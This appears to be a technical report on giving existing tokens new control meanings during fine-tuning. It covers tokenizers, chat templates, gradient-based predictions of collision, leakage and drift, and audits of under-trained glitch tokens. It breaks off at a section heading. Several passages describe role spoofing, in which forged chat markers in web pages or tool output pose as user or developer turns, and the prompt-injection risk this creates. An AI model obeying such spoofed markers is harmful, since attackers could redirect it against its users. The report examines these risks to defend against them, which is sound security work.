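# Side effects of giving existing tokens new control meanings in fine-tuning

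## How a token or string comes to control a model

Developers who build on large language models often want part of the input to work as a signal instead of as text to continue. The signal may mark where a user's message ends, identify a passage that came from a search tool, or control whether the model reasons at length before it answers. Developers usually create it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Some add a new token to the model's vocabulary. Others give an existing token or string a new control meaning, which this report calls overloading. Overloading avoids changing the vocabulary, but the training may disturb the model's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the signal, and ordinary text or an attacker's text may trigger the signal.

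### From text to token IDs

Before a model reads text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into units called tokens and replaces each with its token ID, which is its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Qwen, Alibaba's model family, builds its vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. As the Qwen2.5 edition of Qwen's *Key Concepts* describes it, the procedure starts with the 256 possible bytes, merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a body of text into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is as large as the developers want. Frequent words become single tokens, while rarer ones stay in pieces, such as "tokenization", which becomes "token" plus "ization". The tokenizer can encode any text because the single bytes remain in the vocabulary.

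Qwen has 151,643 tokens for ordinary text. It also has control tokens, which mark structure or switch behaviour. The Qwen Team compares these to the keywords of a programming language. Qwen2.5 had 22: one that ends a document, two for chat turns, two for tool calls, eleven for vision and six for code. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a vocabulary size of 151,669, so Qwen3 has 26 entries beyond ordinary text.

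The ID by itself carries no meaning. What matters is two lists of learned numbers that belong to it. The input vector is what the model reads in place of the token, and spelling plays no part in it. The model's layers, whose weights serve every token alike, combine the input vectors of everything so far into a single vector h. To pick the next token, the model compares h with the output vector u of every entry in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

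p(i) = exp(u_i · h) / Σ_j exp(u_j · h)

The probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary sum to one, so raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others. Some models use the same vector to represent a token in the input and to compute its output probability. The Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters do this, while those with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters use separate vectors. When the vector is shared, retraining a token's input representation also changes how likely the model is to output that token.

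### A conversation as one sequence

Chat models still continue a single sequence of tokens, even though they appear to exchange messages. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for open models, explains how the software turns a conversation into that sequence. The software stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with content and a role: system (for the developer's standing instructions), user, or assistant. A chat template, a fixed format, writes out the messages in order, with markers that show where each one begins or ends and who sent it.

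In the template that Qwen's *Key Concepts* gives for Qwen3, every turn starts with the im_start marker, followed by the role's name in ordinary text and the message, and ends with the im_end marker. Tool results have no role of their own and appear inside user turns, between a pair of tool-response tags. The template ends by opening an assistant turn for the model to complete. Hugging Face warns that without this opening, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

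These markers control a model only because it was trained to respond to them. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were fine-tuned from the same base model, but Mistral's template wraps each user message in a pair of instruction tags, while Zephyr's labels every message with its speaker. According to Hugging Face, either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong control tokens.

### One marker, two encodings

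The im_start marker is twelve characters long, counting the brackets and bars around the name. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways those characters can reach Qwen3. They can arrive as one reserved token, which the developer has set aside for control uses, or as a split encoding of six ordinary tokens, the kind that make up any other text. Both decode to identical text, so a person who reads the request, or a log of it, cannot tell which one the model received.

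The two encodings give the model very different inputs. The reserved token supplies a single vector, which appeared at every real turn boundary during chat training, while the split encoding supplies six vectors that are common in ordinary writing and code. The model may still recognise the marker from those six, much as it recognises a rare word in pieces, but it has to infer this from context. Six is the length of the tokenizer's standard split, and Zhan and colleagues count 90 ways to build the same string from ordinary tokens. Software settings outside the model determine which form it receives, and experiments on forged markers have found that the form can make a large difference to an attack.

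An older note, Qwen's *Tokenization*, gives the token IDs for a line of code that prints the text of another marker, the one that ends a document. If the tokenizer treats the marker as ordinary characters, the line becomes eight tokens, with the IDs 1350, 9639, 91, 8691, 723, 427, 91 and 82598. If it recognises the marker, the line becomes four tokens, with the IDs 1350, 445, 151643 and 899. Only the word "print" keeps its ID. The quotation marks and parentheses around the marker also become different tokens, because an ordinary token can combine them with characters from the marker.

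### Four ways to make a control signal

Many developers leave spare entries in the vocabulary for later use, and the simplest approach is to train one of these reserved tokens. Qwen-7B came with 205 of them. Analytics Vidhya's *Microsoft Launches Two Powerful Phi-4 Reasoning Models* reports that Microsoft repurposed two of Phi-4's placeholder tokens to separate the model's internal reasoning from other text. This counts as overloading because the tokens already existed, but it is a mild case, since placeholders have no ordinary use that the new meaning could disrupt. They may also have had almost no training, and models can react erratically to such tokens.

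Overwriting a rarely used text token removes its original string from the vocabulary. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*, built two small models that answer questions from supplied documents, and turned the last 19 tokens of the vocabulary into control tokens for purposes such as marking the start and end of a query. In byte-pair encoding, the last tokens come from the last merges, so they help least in compressing text. In this vocabulary they were also among the least trained. Each token kept its ID but got a new string. As a result, the tokenizer can no longer represent the word "catching" or the number 737 as one token, and has to assemble them from smaller pieces.

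This is the simplest form of overloading, and Langlais and colleagues deliberately chose it over reserved tokens. They argue that keeping a stock of reserved tokens leaves many of them untrained, wastes those that are never put to their planned use, and adds a risk of prompt injection, in which a model mistakes text it reads, such as text on a web page, for an instruction and obeys it.

A developer can also give an ordinary string a special role without changing the vocabulary. Qwen3 switches between long reasoning and direct answers based on two flags, `/think` and `/no_think`, which users can type into their messages. The Qwen Team taught the rule with fine-tuning examples in which the flag matched the style of the answer. For longer conversations, the team inserted several flags at random into the user's turns and had the answer follow the last one. Some examples had no flag, so that reasoning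 stayed the default.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on another family of reasoning models, describes the same two flags at the end of each user message. Qwen3 also has a second switch, an empty reasoning block in the template, which Nemotron-Cascade's developers dropped after the explicit flags changed modes more reliably in early experiments. Using the flags this way is also overloading. Unlike reserved tokens, the flags are made of characters that still serve as ordinary text elsewhere, and they have no reserved ID that the software could withhold from untrusted text, so a file path containing the same characters looks just like a command.

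Adding a new token avoids overloading an existing one, so it serves as a comparison case. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* documents a function that copies a chat template from one model to another, in its example from Qwen3-0.6B to Llama-3.2-1B. The function adds any tokens that the receiving tokenizer lacks and enlarges the model's table of vectors to match. By default it rounds the size up to a multiple of 64 and fills the gap with dummy tokens. The new control tokens have no earlier meaning in the receiving model to lose. If a side effect is just as strong with a new token, reusing an old one cannot have caused it, and the fine-tuning itself is the more likely cause.

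### Declared special, or merely added

A token can control a model even if the surrounding software doesn't treat it as special. Hugging Face's *Added Tokens* defines an added token as a string that the tokenizer matches as one unit. A separate yes-or-no setting marks the token as special, which determines whether the software skips it when converting IDs back into text. The setting also affects other features, including an option that splits special tokens into smaller pieces during encoding. An added token that isn't marked as special stays in one piece and gets none of this special handling.

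Qwen3 has both added tokens that its configuration declares special and added tokens that it does not. Zhan and colleagues found 12 that the splitting option leaves whole because they are not declared special, including the tags around tool calls, tool results and reasoning. The other 14 of the 26 are declared special, including im_start. A Qwen configuration file posted in the forum thread *How to understand the special tokens?* lists 13 by name, two chat markers and eleven vision tokens. The end-of-document marker would be the 14th.

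A token's ID and vectors are the same whether or not it is declared special, so the model has no access to the declaration. A developer can change the declaration by editing a file. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning / tokenizer.json* records one such edit, which set the tokens for reasoning and for filling in missing code to non-special. Software that strips special tokens from its output will then leave the reasoning tags in.

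### Where effects appear and what sets them off

When an input contains a control signal, the model may follow it as intended, miss it, or follow it when it should not. Other effects appear on inputs that contain no signal, so a test of whether the signal works will not find them. A small example is the loss of the single token for "catching", which affects every text containing that word. An overloaded token may also become more probable and appear where the user wanted ordinary text, which is called output leakage. Training on the new meaning can also shift parameters that all inputs share. This weight drift does not depend on which token the developer picked. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small added correction, limits what the training can change, but the correction still acts on every input.

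Qwen writes of control tokens that "In theory, they do not exist in the input texts" and appear only after the software has processed the text. In practice, people may paste text that contains them. For example, a programmer who asks a model about chat templates may include a sample template. If the tokenizer converts a marker in the sample to the reserved token, the model receives a message boundary in the middle of the question. This is a collision, in which ordinary input happens to contain an overloaded token or string and so triggers its control meaning.

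An attacker who controls a web page or a tool's output can deliberately include text made to look as if it came from the user or the developer, which is called role spoofing. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that tokenizers that recognise control strings inside ordinary input lead to mishaps at best and security holes like SQL injection at worst. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form meant for data. A copy of OpenAI's tokenizer library tiktoken, hosted by GeneNetwork, includes a comment advising care not to encode special tokens by accident, because people can use them to trick a model.

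Accidental collisions and deliberate attacks work through the same mechanism but require different precautions. A code comment in Qwen's *update tokenization.py* advises making the text of special tokens as different as possible from regular text. An odd spelling makes accidental collisions rare, but it offers little protection against an attacker, who can look it up in the published tokenizer.

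## What theory predicts when a token changes meaning

Fine-tuning, like the original training, has the model predict each next token in an example, then adjusts the model's weights to make the right token more likely. The formula for these adjustments shows which weights change when a token takes on a new meaning. Four possible side effects follow from it: collision, loss of the old meaning, output leakage and weight drift.

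### Which numbers one prediction changes

The loss for a single prediction is L = −log p(y), where y is the token that comes next in the text. It is zero if the model gave y a probability of one, and it grows as that probability falls. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which is how fast L changes as each number in the model increases, and moves each number a small step in the direction that lowers L. The learning rate, η, scales the size of the step.

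Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, wrote out the gradients for a token's two vectors. For the output vectors they are:

∂L/∂u_y = (p(y) − 1) h, for the token that comes next

∂L/∂u_i = p(i) h, for every other token

A training step moves the correct token's output vector towards the hidden state h and all the others away from it. Every output vector gets a gradient at every prediction, because the softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities, divides by a sum over the whole vocabulary. But the gradients differ greatly in size. A token with a probability of 0.00003 hardly moves when another token is correct. Once fine-tuning makes it the correct token, the size of its gradient jumps to 0.99997 times that of h.

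An input vector gets a gradient only when its token occurs in the input. Press and Wolf studied recurrent networks, which read one word per step. In a transformer, the design of nearly all current language models, a prediction can draw on any earlier token, so the input vectors of all tokens in the preceding text get a gradient. Weight decay, a routine pull of weights towards zero, can still shrink the vectors of absent tokens, which helps auditors find poorly trained tokens. The gradient also passes back through h into the layers between h and the input vectors, so the weights in those layers, which all tokens share, can change with every example.

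Many small and medium-sized models, such as Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, use the same vector for a token in both input and output, according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026). Each of these tied vectors gets the sum of the input and output gradients. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) trained a tied model with a billion parameters and found that about 70% of the gradient on the shared vectors came from the output side. They measured only the first 1,000 steps of training from scratch, so the split in fine-tuning may differ.

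### Collision and loss of the old meaning

Suppose a developer overloads the token for an uncommon word, and every fine-tuning example uses it as a signal. Each occurrence moves the token's input vector towards values that make the signal work, and no example moves it back towards the word's original meaning. When a user later types the word, the tokenizer produces the same ID and the model receives the altered vector. In a collision, the model then carries out the control action. Loss of the old meaning is harder to notice, because the model does nothing unusual but no longer represents the word's original meaning.

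Context could prevent both. The layers combine a token's vector with the text around it, so a model can learn to treat an ID as a signal at the start of a message and as a word everywhere else. But training favors this distinction only if the data contain both uses. If they contain only the signal, a model that responds to the ID alone can reach the same loss as one that also uses the context.

To confirm either effect, a tester could run the model before and after fine-tuning on ordinary sentences that contain the word, and on the same sentences with a synonym in its place. If a control action appears with the word but not with the synonym, that is a collision. If the model takes no control action but predicts the rest of the sentence worse than before, and does so only with the original word, it has lost the old meaning. Langlais and colleagues report that their reassigned tokens had essentially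 lost their previous meaning after a handful of training steps, but they don't give a measurement. Rare tokens should have less meaning to lose, since their input vectors had few updates before fine-tuning.

### Output leakage

If fine-tuning makes the overloaded token c the correct answer in one context, its score also changes in others. With the layers held fixed, one step on a context with vector h changes the score of c in another context, with vector h′, by

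η (1 − p(c)) (h · h′)

The last factor is large when the model represents the two contexts similarly. A token that marks the end of a tool call should therefore first appear by mistake in places that resemble the end of a tool call, perhaps the end of a code sample.

A vocabulary of four tokens shows how such a change affects the softmax. In some ordinary context, three ordinary tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the overloaded token has a score of −8. A score that low is realistic for a token the model has hardly ever had to produce. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains that models learn to give strongly negative scores to tokens that are never the right answer. Suppose that training then raises the overloaded token's score to 1 and leaves the others unchanged.

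| Token | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token A | 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary token B | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary token C | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Overloaded token | −8 | 0.00003 | 1 | 0.20 |

Software that always picks the most likely token would still pick A, so a test that checked only its output would miss the problem. Software that samples from the probabilities would emit the control token one time in five. If that token ends the message, emitting it once cuts the answer short. Leakage can also build up unnoticed, because probability grows exponentially with the score. The overloaded token has a probability of 0.0006 at a score of −5, 0.012 at −2, and 0.20 at 1.

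Training corrects leakage in the contexts that appear in the training data. If the overloaded token has a probability of 0.20 in an ordinary training context, the gradient pushes its output vector away with a strength of 0.20 times h. Fine-tuning examples usually contain ordinary words around the signal, and training on those words corrects some of the leakage. Leakage should therefore last longest in kinds of text that the examples leave out. Measuring the token's probability at every position in such text, before and after fine-tuning, would test this prediction.

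### Weight drift

The calculation for leakage held the layers fixed, which ordinary fine-tuning does not. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derived a more general result for how one training step on an input a changes the predictions on another input b:

change in log p on b ≈ −η · A(b) · K(b, a) · G(a)

For the standard loss, G is the model's prediction minus the correct answer, as in the gradients above. K measures how similarly the scores on the two inputs depend on the model's parameters. A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability, accounting for the constraint that probabilities sum to one.

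Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for images of a 9, because the network treats the two shapes as similar, but barely changes it for images that look nothing like a 4. They suggest that the same mechanism may explain why a fine-tuned language model sometimes answers one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another. The formula covers a single small training step. To extend it to a whole training run, they assume that the relative influence of one input on others stays fairly stable, which they checked in experiments.

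K does not require the two inputs to share a token, so drift can occur whichever token the developer picks. To find out whether overloading an existing token adds to the drift, the developer could repeat the fine-tuning with a newly added token and compare the two models on text that contains neither token.

The ratios between ordinary tokens' probabilities can also be used to tell drift from leakage. Under the softmax, leakage reduces every ordinary token's probability by the same proportion, so in the four-token example token A stays 2.7 times as likely as token B. If these ratios change on text without the overloaded token, then h or the ordinary output vectors must have changed, which is drift.

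### What LoRA, frozen vectors and ordinary text should change

To limit side effects during training, developers commonly use LoRA, freeze everything except the overloaded token's own vectors, or mix ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. The gradients suggest that these methods help with different problems.

| Side effect | Does LoRA reduce it? | Does training only the token's own vectors reduce it? | Does mixing in ordinary text reduce it? |
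|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | No | No | Only if the text uses the token in its old sense |
| Loss of the old meaning | Partly, if the token's vectors stay fixed | No | Only if the text uses the token in its old sense |
| Output leakage | Uncertain | Only if the output vector stays fixed too | Yes |
| Weight drift | Partly | Yes, entirely | Yes, for text similar to the mix |

LoRA's effect on leakage depends on whether the developer sets the token's vectors to train. In Hugging Face's software, LoRA corrects only the matrices the developer selects, and other parts of the model train only if the developer lists them. If the token's vectors stay fixed, the model can make the token more likely only by changing h. Land and Bartolo point out that the output vectors of under-trained tokens lie in a similar direction, since training pushes them all away from the same average. If the repurposed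 token is under-trained, an h that favours it would tend to favour the others too, so leakage could include unused tokens the developer never touched.

The model may also fail to learn the signal. In a forum post, *Special tokens & Embeddings requries grad?*, a user who had added special tokens to a small Gemma model and trained it with LoRA reported that the tokens' vectors never changed and that the model never produced the tokens. This is one person's report, and it concerns new tokens, but it is what one would expect from the gradients when the vectors aren't trained. There is better evidence that LoRA reduces drift. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured 0.6% forgetting with LoRA against 19.9% with full fine-tuning, although in BERT, an older model that does not generate text.

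The prediction is clearest when most of the model is frozen. Hugging Face's *Trainable Tokens* documents a method that trains only the vectors of chosen tokens. If the developer also freezes the layers, h stays exactly the same on any input without the overloaded token, and the ratios between ordinary tokens cannot change. Leakage is then possible only through the token's own output vector. If the model reads the signal but never writes it, the token does not need a new output vector, so the developer can freeze that too, provided the model has separate input and output vectors. Text without the token then gets exactly the same predictions as before. This is impossible in a tied model, where training the input vector also changes the output vector. The drawback of freezing is that one or two vectors have to hold everything the model learns about the signal, and they may not be enough for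 a complicated behaviour.

Mixing in ordinary text adds the old objective to the new one. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, write the combined loss as

L_mix = (1 − q) L_new + q L_old

where q is the share of text from the original training data. The second term pushes back against leakage and drift in the contexts that this text covers. They found 1% enough to prevent forgetting in models of up to 1.27 billion parameters, while *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that such mixing did little by itself at a similar size.

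Mixing a small random share of ordinary text into the fine-tuning data is unlikely to protect the old meaning of a rare token. In a run of 30 million tokens, a 1% share is 300,000 tokens, and a token that normally appears once in a million would appear there 0.3 times on average. The developer would have to add sentences that use the token in its old sense. The model would have to tell the two uses apart from context, which could make the control signal less reliable.

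### Removing the old text from the tokenizer

Langlais and colleagues avoided this conflict by removing old text such as "catching" from the tokenizer. The word cannot trigger the signal, and the change to the old input vector no longer affects it. Only the new marker string could produce the ID. Developers can check for this by converting the ID to text, encoding the text again, and seeing whether the same ID comes back. Land and Bartolo use this test to find tokens that no text produces.

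The model then has to recognise the word from its pieces. In *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026), a model whose tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la" had put the full name together by its fifth layer. "Catching" may be harder at first, because the old tokenizer normally kept the word whole, so the model would rarely have seen it in pieces.

Removing the text also leaves the output vector unchanged. When fine-tuning begins, the model still gives the old ID a high score wherever "catching" would fit, but that ID now stands for a control token. In these contexts, leakage should be worst before training and fade as training lowers the score, which is the reverse of the four-token example. Testing the model after fine-tuning on sentences where "catching" is the expected next word would show whether any leakage remains.

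If the developer leaves the old text in place, the word stays a single token and the model can still write it. But ordinary text containing the word still maps to the overloaded ID, so one pair of vectors has to serve both meanings. Whether the meanings collide, and whether the old one is lost, then depends on how well the model can distinguish them by context.

### Where a new token starts

An overloaded token starts fine-tuning with its old vectors, so the model's predictions don't change until training begins. A new token needs starting vectors, and poorly chosen ones can damage the model's predictions immediately. Hewitt (2021), in *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, added three names from *The Lord of the Rings* to the small version of GPT-2 and gave them small random vectors, then the default in Hugging Face's software. The model then continued a sentence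 about dogs with only the new names.

The cause is the softmax, which depends only on differences between scores. Ordinary scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as −98, −99 and −100. But a new token with a vector near zero has a score near 0, so it gets 8% of the probability when added to the first set and practically all of it when added to the second. Hewitt found that some models have learned scores of the second kind. This is the closest published parallel to output leakage, although it comes from the starting values of the new token's vector and not from training on a new meaning.

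Hewitt's remedy is to initialize the new token's vector to the average of all existing vectors. The token's probability then cannot exceed 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of existing tokens. For a vocabulary the size of Qwen3's, that is less than a thousandth of a percent. This bound holds only until the new token first appears in the input, because the model may respond unpredictably to a vector it has never received as input. When Hewitt fine-tuned four models with 100 added words each, averaging sped up learning in three of them. It did not help GPT-2 large, which had shown no problem with small random vectors.

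Averaging has since become the default in Hugging Face's library and in PyTorch's *resize_token_embeddings*, but it gives every new token the same or nearly the same vector. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation*, added thousands of codes for items such as rental clothes and found that fine-tuning did not fully separate their vectors. When they trained the new vectors on descriptions of the items before fine-tuning, with the rest of the model frozen, the precision of the top five results on a recruitment task was 21.6% higher than with plain fine-tuning from the average. The method also involved 16,000 extra training steps, so the better starting point may not account for the whole gain. A developer who adds two or three markers has far fewer vectors to separate.

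Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Initialization Loss*, compared more than 20 methods by adding 25,600 Hindi tokens to a model from NVIDIA. The best methods averaged only the vectors of the smaller tokens that previously spelled out each new token. The leading version needed about 50 training steps to reach a loss that the general average reached in about 321. It also treated each new token's input and output vectors differently. Lengthening the input vectors to match those of existing Hindi tokens helped, but doing the same to the output vectors raised the starting loss from 7.4 to 17.6, probably by inflating the new tokens' scores. A tied model, such as the one in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), cannot treat input and output differently, because each new token has only one starting vector.

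## Audits of vocabularies for tokens the model barely learned

An existing token starts with the vectors from earlier training, unlike a new token, whose starting vectors the developer chooses. For some existing tokens, the model learned almost nothing in that training. Models can react strangely to these under-trained tokens, also called glitch tokens, even though they look like good candidates for overloading because they have little meaning to lose. Since 2023, researchers have searched the vocabularies of many models to find them.

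### The SolidGoldMagikarp tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe finding the first of these tokens by accident. To study how GPT-2 and related models organise their vocabulary, they had grouped the tokens' input vectors into clusters. Most clusters had a clear theme, but the token nearest the centre was often unrelated to it. The same few odd strings kept appearing there, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat that string, it answered "distribute".

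They then asked an early instruction-following version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens that it shares with GPT-2. After a second round with ChatGPT, 374 tokens remained that the models had trouble repeating. Of these, 241 were mostly fragments of ordinary words, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT turned into "sovereignty". The models responded to the other 133 with evasions, insults, unrelated words or claims that the user lacked permission.

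Odd spelling is unlikely to be why models fail on anomalous tokens, according to a follow-up test in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023). Rumbelow and Watkins showed three models a few examples of copying a string and then gave them new strings to copy. GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's tokenizer, copied all 100 English words and all 100 nonsense strings, but only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens. The small GPT-2 copied 82 of the words, 89 of the nonsense strings and 18 of the anomalous tokens. The largest GPT-2 copied 43 of the anomalous tokens, but still did far worse on them than on nonsense strings. The tokenizer splits a nonsense string into several familiar tokens, but it encodes each anomalous string as a single token that the model barely learned.

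Such tokens exist because developers build the tokenizer and train the model in separate steps, often on different text. Readers traced several of the strings to a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per comment. Some members had posted tens of thousands of times, so their usernames appeared often enough in the tokenizer's text for byte-pair encoding to give them their own tokens. If the developers leave such pages out of the training data, those tokens almost never appear in training. Their input vectors stay close to their starting values, while training keeps lowering their scores as possible outputs.

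### Reactions that survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on other material does not necessarily remove these reactions. In *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models*, janus and jdp (2023) asked OpenAI's fine-tuned models to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp" and noted a token that each one strongly favoured in its reply. They then looked up that token's probability in five base models, the versions before instruction tuning.

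| Fine-tuned model | Probability of its favoured token | In the matching base model | Highest in the other base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 24% | 0.30% | 0.20% |
| text-babbage-001 | 65% | 0.46% | 0.19% |
| text-curie-001 | 12% | 2.8% | 0.007% |
| text-davinci-002 | 99.99% | 32% | 0.04% |
| text-davinci-003 | 99.8% | 33% | 0.06% |

The last two rows are the most convincing because the differences are very large and the correct match was known in advance. OpenAI built both models on code-davinci-002. The difference for text-ada-001 is too small to mean much, and two other fine-tuned models matched none of the five. The figures come from one anomalous token, though janus and jdp report similar results with others.

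The reaction may survive fine-tuning because ordinary instruction data would rarely contain this token, so its input vector would receive few gradient updates and hardly change. The layers did change, and the reaction became sharper. The base model code-davinci-002 put about a third of the probability on the start of "disperse" and another third on the start of "distribute", while each fine-tuned model put almost all of it on one of them. That may be a general effect of the fine-tuning, since janus and jdp note that text-davinci-002 often puts nearly all its probability on its first choice. In either case, a developer who gives a new meaning to such a token has to override the arbitrary behaviour it already pushes the model towards.

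Instruction tuning seems to change the output vectors more in some models than in others. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, broke the matrix of output vectors into its main directions and listed the 20 tokens that scored highest along each. In Gemma-2-2B, the lists were the same before and after instruction tuning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, words in Turkish, Korean and English replaced several groups of brackets and punctuation. The comparison covered only 30 directions, so it would miss a change to one rare token. But the matrix was enough to find a known glitch token in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B without running the model.

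### How Land and Bartolo find under-trained tokens

Asking a model to repeat every token in its vocabulary is slow, so Land and Bartolo first use the tokens' embedding vectors to narrow the search. They then test the model only on the tokens that seem most likely to be undertrained.

The audit first excludes tokens that cannot go into a test prompt, either because no text produces them or because they stand for only part of a character. It then scores each remaining token, using a method that depends on whether the model shares one set of vectors between input and output. If the input and output vectors are separate, the score is the length of the input vector. Weight decay shrinks the input vectors of tokens that never appear in training, so a very short vector suggests that the model has rarely read the token.

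Length is a poor guide in a tied model, because the output side changes every vector at every step. Land and Bartolo use direction instead. They take n tokens that they know to be unused, such as numbered placeholders, and average their output vectors:

u_ref = (1/n) Σ u_i

They then measure how far the direction of each token's vector is from that average:

C(i) = 1 − (u_i · u_ref) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_ref‖)

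The score is 0 for a vector that points the same way as the average and 1 for a vector at right angles to it. Training pushes all unused tokens in a similar direction, so a score near 0 suggests that the model barely learned the token.

The 2% of tokens with the most suspicious scores go on to a repetition test. Its three prompts repeat the candidate token so often that a model should almost certainly produce it next. One gives a long series of identical inputs and outputs, another has an assistant explain what a phrase means, and the third just repeats the token. The model generates three tokens after each prompt, and Land and Bartolo record the highest probability the candidate receives at any point. If that probability is below 1%, they count the token as under-trained.

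OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, has public training data, so the method's scores could be compared with how often each token occurred in it. The scores correlated with these counts for tokens ranging from rare to extremely common. When the repetition test was run on all 49,575 eligible tokens, 191 failed. Testing only the top 2%, or 993 tokens, found 175 of these, missing about one in twelve but requiring only a fiftieth as many tests.

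*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that looks for clusters in the token vectors. It reports precision of up to 99.44% but an average recall of 63.20%, so the method missed more than a third of the glitch tokens on average. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a classifier trained on the model's internal activity, and reports that this took 40% less time than existing methods.

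### How common they are

Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in every model they tested, typically between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. The percentages in this selection are calculated from their counts.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 | 0.35% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
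| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.6% |

The first two rows support the explanation that a mismatch between tokenizer and training data leaves tokens under-trained. GPT-NeoX and OLMo use the same tokenizer, but only GPT-NeoX was trained on the data used to build it. OLMo has almost 18 times as many under-trained tokens. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J show the same pattern with another shared tokenizer, and "SolidGoldMagikarp" fails the test in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. The two Gemma models also share a vocabulary, yet their counts differ fourfold, so a developer cannot assume that a token under-trained in one model is under-trained in another.

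For some models, the counts are probably too low. Only 2% of the vocabulary goes through the repetition test, so the count can never exceed 2%. In Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 candidates failed, which suggests that more tokens further down the list would have failed too.

A single file can be enough to create a token that the model barely learns. The developers of StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, published the text used to train its tokenizer. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens to one document that demonstrates how long a Java variable name can be. *From Where Words Come* (2026) attributes 44% of the under-trained tokens in the smallest StarCoder2 model to variable names and their parts. In two other coding models with larger vocabularies, most under-trained tokens were characters or words from non-Latin scripts.

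Developers with access to the training data can look for the problem before training starts. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, a 2026 position paper, argues that they seldom do. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on training a model with 120 billion parameters, describes one such check. The developers counted how often each of 131,072 tokens occurred in their data and found that a large group never did. Some stood for the native digits of Indian scripts, and others for tabs and Windows line endings, which an earlier cleaning step had erased from the code. After the developers corrected the data, the tab and line-ending tokens appeared in it. Users will type both kinds of text, so giving these "unused" tokens control meanings would have risked collisions with ordinary input.

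Recent estimates are much higher. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the whole vocabulary of ten models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4, and classed between 11.9% and 19.5% of tokens as glitch tokens. Most of the difference comes from the definition. They asked each model to repeat a token, spell it and count its characters, and classed it as a glitch token if any answer was wrong. A model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters. Even with the repetition task alone, about 9% of the tokens in Llama-3.1-8B failed, compared with 0.43% in Land and Bartolo's test of Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Tang and colleagues counted any token the model didn't copy exactly after a single request, while Land and Bartolo counted only tokens that the model could hardly produce even after many repetitions.

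Raemon and CronoDAS (2023), in *Glitch Tokens*, define a glitch token as one that causes anomalous output, whatever the reason. A developer looking for a token with little existing meaning needs to know how much training it had, and strange output is weak evidence of that. For example, GlitchPatch cites a report of odd replies from Claude Opus 5 as a recent case. In that report, Hruss's *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, the trigger is a short message that refers to text below it and then breaks off. Hruss suspects that the model treats the message as unfinished and continues it, which would not require an under-trained token. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, describes a more typical example, a single token that the model sometimes interpreted as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression.

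Tokens that models handle badly also turn up in ordinary use. When Tang and colleagues ran four standard benchmarks on the ten models, 1.9% of the questions contained at least one token that the model being tested had failed on. The share was 7.6% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. These figures use the loose definition, and the share for severely under-trained tokens must be smaller. Still, a developer who overloads a token because the model handles it poorly cannot assume that users, especially those who write code, will never type it.

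### Control tokens in the audits

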